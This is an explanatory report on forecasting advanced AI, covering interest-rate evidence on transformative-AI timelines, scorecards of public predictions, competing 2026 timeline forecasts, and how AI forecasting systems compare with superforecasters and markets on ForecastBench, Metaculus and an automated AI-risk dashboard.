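The government bond market avoids two of these problems, since trading is heavy and nobody disputes whether a bond has paid. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond prices showed investors did not expect transformative AI soon. They use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

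People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. If either belief became common, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. A standard formula in economics expresses this as

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not be alive, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common definition of explosive growth, implies 31%.

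Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty about when transformative AI would arrive. In their model, it has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. The table shows how much different forecasts of its arrival should add to the real rate on 30-year bonds.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
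| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual US rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Real rates in the countries they studied had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years and did not see a high chance of it within 30 to 50 years.

The table also shows the limits of the method. Real rates rose by about two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. A change that large would hide the effect of investors giving transformative AI a 10% chance by 2043 rather than none. Interest rates can therefore provide evidence against a widespread belief in very short timelines, but are too imprecise to measure a more moderate belief.

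Readers of the argument disagreed about whether investors had considered transformative AI. One commented that prices reflect only the thinking traders have done, and that hardly any had estimated its probability. Others replied that the arguments were public and that anyone who spotted such a large mistake could profit from it. They also disagreed about how well markets had handled COVID-19. US share prices began to crash on February 20, 2020, two weeks after one commenter's household had discussed stocking up. Another thought investors had been sensible to wait for proof that the virus was spreading in several countries, which came at about the same time as the crash.

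Another reply is that some investors do expect transformative AI soon but can't profit from that belief. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (the EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect public information) argues that the bet ties up an investor's money until the money stops mattering. Such an investor would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending can't move interest rates.

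Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this. An investor who bets on rising rates can take the profit as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen well before the technology arrives. The bet fails if AI kills everyone before the market reacts, but someone who expected that outcome would still gain by borrowing cheaply and spending the money first. This answer seems right for a gradual transition, where opinion has time to change. It is weaker if AI goes from useful to transformative within a year or two.

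*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Decker, 2025) questions the theory that it will, because growth can mean better goods as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar will buy something far more valuable in 2040 than anything on sale today, people may want to save more, and interest rates could fall. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), by contrast, households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough.

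*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bond yields before and after 15 releases from five AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. By the interest-rate argument, the releases made investors expect slower growth, consider an extreme outcome less likely, or both. The method can't distinguish expectations of extinction from expectations of extreme abundance, because bonds would be useless after either.

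Fifteen falls of that size would add up to 1.8 percentage points in two years unless yields rose again between releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that total. It found that long-term yields moved in one direction after releases of closed models and in the other after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The overall effect of AI releases on yields may therefore be smaller than the first study implied. Both results suggest that bond investors respond to AI news, but not that the level of interest rates can reliably predict when advanced AI will arrive.

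### Public predictions and how people remember them

Two scorecards from autumn 2026 give almost opposite impressions of public predictions about AI. AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 claims selected as among the loudest, and of the five resolved by September, one had come true. In October, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months, with company leaders the main exception.

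All four of the Ledger's missed predictions were too optimistic about AI. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code. The oldest miss dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

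Todd suggests that when company leaders expected something within six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. A prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the Ledger but a fairly good forecast by this standard. Relying on the leaders' dates would do little harm in planning for the next decade but could lead to expensive mistakes in planning next year's staffing.

*AI 2027* overestimated performance on a software benchmark in mid-2025 but underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped create the scenario, but their estimate was not favorable to it. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate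 forecasts. The scenario described the path its creators thought most likely, not their median forecast, so the year in its title is a poor guide to their average expectations.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made the next year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, wrongly called the forecast "pure fantasy". Many careful forecasters were almost as surprised as Marcus by the progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

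At the end of 2024, Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks they listed include understanding a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins.

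The odds are better evidence of Brundage's views than of Marcus's. Considering only the money, Brundage should accept the bet only if he thinks the chance of success is above 91%, while Marcus should accept if he thinks it is anything lower. Three of the tasks require Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries. Brundage would lose if AI did the other seven but none of these, so the result may depend on the judges' taste, and a win for Marcus would not show that AI had progressed slowly.

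The choice of predictions explains much of the difference between the two scorecards. Attention-grabbing claims tend to be extreme, and extreme claims about the near future usually fail. Todd looked mostly at benchmarks and revenue, where a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years before its deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. Selection also affects which forecasters people remember. If 200 commentators each make a prediction with a 2% chance of coming true, about four will be right, and people may remember those four as unusually perceptive.

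A prediction's score also depends on how the scorer interprets it. Hinton predicted that AI would be better than radiologists, but the Ledger scores him on whether AI displaced them. It cites growth in the number of US radiologists from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, which shows that AI had not displaced them but doesn't measure whether it was better at their work.

The only success listed in the Ledger is just as ambiguous. The Ledger credits the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at no less than 16%, about twice the figure given by Paul Christiano, his counterpart in the bet. Yudkowsky was closer, but neither had said it would probably happen.

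A fair comparison would need every forecast each person made, with its probability and deadline. Few public figures keep such a record. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, comes closer than most because it publishes dated probability ranges.

### November 2026: the same evidence, two conclusions

During 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, repeatedly moved his forecasts earlier. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for the "automated coder" milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August he had moved his median to November 2027. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was then January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

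A simple model in the August update shows why people with the same information can differ so much. It takes the number of times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts one and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed of 2 times normal, a doubling time of five months and a speed of 20 times normal at the milestone. The result must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes only his estimate of the current speed.

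| Current speed with AI | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

METR thought its study understated the effect, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues thought the Anthropic staff probably overstated it. The forecast shifts by more than a year and a half depending on which estimate of the present effect is used.

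On November 10 the project shortened its forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied most on a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had projected for five months later.

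All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. At that point, a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. They treated the surprise mainly as evidence that the model was wrong. It is also a reason to question the measurement, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.2.

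Several simpler methods supported the new forecast, with dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But the methods are not independent, because several use Anthropic's figures or its employees' reports, and a bias in those would shift their results in the same direction.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation. For example, AI might find new drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

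The two groups could both be right about much of this, since a company might automate its research in 2027 while hospitals and courts change slowly. They disagree more directly about research. Kapoor and colleagues see AI improving rapidly on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from how much AI speeds up people's work, and that speedup could grow for some time before AI can choose and complete good projects alone.

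| Claim | When someone could score it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 | End of 2027 | The definition depends on a choice no company may ever face |
| 35% to 65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 | End of 2027 | A forecast of 50% gets the same Brier score either way |
| AI agents can't yet do open-ended research | Each time researchers repeat the test | The claim has no date by which agents will succeed |
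| Institutions set the pace of change | After several years of data on AI use and its effects | The claim has no number or deadline |

The condition about a deliberate slowdown could make the first claim impossible to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report from late November that Anthropic had postponed its next training run and introduced a two-week wait for AI self-improvement. If the milestone does not arrive in 2027, the forecasters could blame such delays, so they should say in advance how long a delay must be to count.

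Repeated tests of AI-written research would give the clearest comparison, especially if both groups stated the probability that reviewers will accept a paper by a given date. If reviewers were still rejecting AI-written papers at the end of 2027, the project's forecast would almost certainly have been wrong. If reviewers began accepting them, Kapoor and colleagues would have been too doubtful about AI's ability to do research, but they could still be right that institutions change slowly.

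## AI models as a crowd of forecasters

Researchers can directly compare AI with skilled human forecasters, because both can answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of these systems are small crowds, since they combine several forecasts by language models.

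### How an AI forecasting system works

Developers usually put a language model inside a scaffold, a program that leads it through research and reasoning in stages. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the resulting system as similar to any other AI, but slower and more expensive because it does more work.

Metaculus enters some simple systems in its own contests for "bots", or automated forecasters. Each bot searches for news and gives a language model a summary, along with the question and its resolution rule. The model writes how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could be right. It then gives a probability. The bot typically repeats this five times and submits a combination of the probabilities.

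Stronger systems do more at each stage. Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions and searches, discards old or irrelevant results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce the final forecast. AIA Forecaster, which Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) built at the investment firm Bridgewater, also has a supervisor that reconciles conflicting forecasts, and it applies statistical corrections for the models' biases.

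A correction might lower a 90% forecast to 80% if the system's earlier 90% forecasts came true only 80% of the time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots also set a minimum and maximum probability. This limits the penalty for a confident mistake. If a bot keeps its forecasts between 2% and 98%, for example, its log score on a question can't be worse than 3.91.

Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Its best simple bot ranked second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other people's scaffolds improved.

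It is less clear which parts of a scaffold matter. Winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, and the others used one. But when Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring contest, none of the 33 features it tested had a statistically significant link to accuracy after correcting for the number of tests. In a more controlled comparison, Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and the higher level scored better every time.

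### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Each round of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

*How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported earlier results in which superforecasters still led. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best was Cassi's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed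 would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The equivalent figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the newer systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.100. Their adjusted score is −0.017, and Cassi's, on later questions, is −0.022. Comparing the two assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in both periods. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less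 reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better by discussing questions and revising their answers. The objection is partly right, because they could not keep updating as news came in, but they could discuss one another's forecasts for several days. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the result.

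The company also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July yet, are too easy to answer from records. Official records can settle almost any good forecasting question, so being answerable from them is not a fault in itself. The complaint is stronger if past data also make the answer easy to predict, because AI systems can search far more data than people can.

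### Do the systems add anything to the market price?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system could therefore score well by copying that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

The table uses Dominus's figures for August 2026 to show how much the price helps. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 50. The institute ran the baseline models itself, without the research tools that outside teams can use.

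| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

When the baseline models weren't shown the price, they did little better than forecasting 50% every time. Even when they were shown it, they did worse than they would have by copying it.

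Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Their results would be significant if each were the only one tested, but about two such results could easily occur by chance in a list this long. However, others had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to treat their results as some evidence of real skill.

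Dominus says that 442 did worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. The count may therefore be a little too high, since some of the 442 could have improved on the older price. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than a forecaster who copied the price shown.

The institute had already disclosed that the best models could see the crowd's forecast. It told Dominus that the due-date price is a suitable reference for systems that can search for current information. It also designed the scoring rule so that a forecaster ranks above the market only by outperforming it. In July it said the results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than beating them. Dominus accepts all this and objects mainly to how other people repeat the claim. The superforecasters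 also saw the market price, and AI can match them even if neither clearly beats the market.

Other evidence on whether AI can beat markets is mixed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that superforecasters added much more information beyond the market price than models did. Vaticinus is a commercial vendor, and it published the study a month before the institute's July announcement. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market prices matched the market. But one company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That would require an advantage over the market or a lot of luck, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them.

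### Ten bots or 274?

Metaculus's contests don't give bots a market price, though the bots may find one in their searches. In July, Good Judgment noted that professional forecasters had led every contest, usually by a large margin. The two contests in 2026 were much closer.

In the spring contest, ten professionals with strong records on Metaculus answered 99 questions that bots also answered. The professionals had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so no bot was picked because of luck on the 99 shared questions.

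Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If an event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

The table gives the average scores from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 70%.

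| Contest | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. In spring, the plausible range for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, and the professionals did better on 64% of the questions. The bots nearly matched the professionals overall because many of the bots' wins were larger.

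Individual professionals led the bots more clearly than the professionals' combined forecast did. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The gap between the two teams' combined forecasts was smaller than their members' scores suggest, so averaging probably helped the bots more. The professionals had already seen one another's forecasts and comments, so taking the median improved their forecasts less.

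A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best. It scored −12.08 in summer, equivalent to giving 62% where the professionals gave 70%. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Accuracy then fell as the team grew, levelling off at around 50 bots.

Shared errors explain why the larger team gained so little from its size. Many bots use the same models and similar news searches. In spring, Metaculus's own 65 bots shared a basic prompt, and nine of the ten highest-ranked outside bot makers in its survey used GPT-5.4. If all bots were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts would reduce the variance of the error to 64% of a single bot's, and averaging 274 would reduce it only to 60%.

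The larger team did worse because of its weaker bots. A few bad forecasts have little effect on a median, but the other 264 bots far outnumbered the best ten, so the median was close to an ordinary bot's forecast. The same thing happened with people in the geopolitical tournament, where small groups of superforecasters beat much larger groups of ordinary forecasters.

Metaculus added bots in order of their scores, so larger teams also had weaker members on average. The contest therefore doesn't show that size itself is harmful. Comparing teams of ten randomly chosen bots with the full team of 274 would isolate the effect of size, and the full team would probably do slightly better.

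### When models discuss their forecasts

A developer can have models share and revise their forecasts instead of just averaging them. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus contest. Groups of three models made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then revised their answers. The researchers took each group's median. Mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while the other groups contained three copies of one model.

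In some groups every model received the same background information, while in others each model received a different part of it. The table gives log scores, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% would score 0.69.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 |
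| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Discussion improved the mixed groups' scores by about 4%, but only the result in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Schneider and Schramm did not correct for having made four comparisons, and a simple correction would raise the p-value to 0.068, just above the usual threshold. Discussion did not improve the scores of groups made up of copies of the same model, presumably because the copies made the same mistakes and produced few new arguments.

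The mixed groups were also more accurate than the copies before any discussion. With the same information, their lead was 0.024, slightly more than they gained from discussion. Choosing different models may therefore matter at least as much as discussion.

The mixed groups gained about as much when all the models had the same information as when each had a different part, so discussion did not seem to work by pooling facts. The background information had not made the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate, so they had little useful information to pool.

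In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) used a longer discussion to forecast the 2026 football World Cup. Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forecast the winners of 12 groups and 32 knockout matches. For each event, the researchers collected 12 independent forecasts and ran four chats among the three models. The models exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed on a winner and a probability.

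The average of the four agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of the 12 independent ones in 31 of the 44 events. Its accuracy was also statistically indistinguishable from that of Polymarket's prices. This is surprising because the models could not search the internet and their training data ended before the tournament draw, while traders knew about recent results and injuries. The strength of national teams may change slowly enough for old information to be useful, and 44 events may be too few to show the market's advantage.

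But Google's Gemini model alone was significantly more accurate than the discussion groups. The other two models were evidently weak enough to cancel the benefit of discussion, just as weaker bots made Metaculus's larger team less accurate. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that nobody could have known beforehand which model would do best, so a mixed group is the safer choice. Their argument is reasonable when the models have no record on similar questions. When they do, a developer can pick the most accurate ones first, as Metaculus did with its ten bots.

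### Does this skill carry over to questions about AI?

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why he stopped believing that AI forecasters were far behind people. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take him a week. One read election results in Amharic, the Ethiopian language, to answer a single question. He works with Preseen, a company that makes such systems, but he also lists their faults, including overconfidence and missed connections.

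The ability to search many records should help less when few of them are relevant. For example, no one can look up how often AI has taken control from humans. Existing tests also provide little evidence of how well models forecast distant events. Metaculus's spring questions resolved within about five months, and half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled.

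Forecasting AI progress may also require a different approach. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots says that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice suits a contest in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", but on AI benchmarks it could reproduce the human habit of expecting progress to slow down. The contest included questions about AI, but Metaculus's analysis divides the scores by type of answer, not by subject. The leading AI forecasters did as badly as the leading human ones on at least one AI question, which was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

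Conditional forecasts, such as the risk of a disaster if a certain law passes, are even harder to test because researchers can score them only if the condition is met. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, researchers need about ten questions to get one they can score.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks models some of these hard questions anyway. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a regularly updated dashboard of AI models' forecasts. AIRO uses the top four eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and includes at most one model from each family. The dashboard launched in September with two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two Anthropic models (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). The headline forecast is the median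 of the four models' forecasts.

The models gave a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050, three times the 2% given by LEAP's experts. The table shows the yearly risk that their forecasts for different dates imply. These figures are approximate, because the medians for different dates may come from different models.

| Period | Total risk by the end | Implied risk per year |
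|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Then to the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2031–2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2051–2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

The forecasts imply that the danger will be greatest between 2031 and 2050. Nobody can yet check the percentages, but readers can assess the reasons the models give for that pattern. Models can also answer hundreds of related questions, which makes contradictions in their forecasts easier to find.

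The four models behind the 6% median for 2050 disagreed. Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Since the median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, the remaining models must both have given between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new model at 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to about 7% even if nothing in the world had changed. To measure a real change in risk, the institute would need to keep asking the old models as well.

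The institute cites the July parity result on ForecastBench to support its use of AI forecasts. But the systems it named in July came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, and included none of the four models on the dashboard. Even a strong score on short-run questions would not establish that a model or a person is accurate about 2050. The models have also probably learned from published human estimates of AI risk, so their agreement with a human group would not be independent confirmation.

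AIRO's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 also depends on AI's capabilities. It rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42, when each model assumed that the best Epoch score in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Faster progress might not itself cause all of the increase, because a high score might also be a sign that companies were racing one another and taking less care.

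A few of AIRO's forecasts will soon be easy to check. The models' median forecast for the top Epoch score on March 10, 2027, was 176. The actual score will show whether they anticipated AI progress better than the human panels did.
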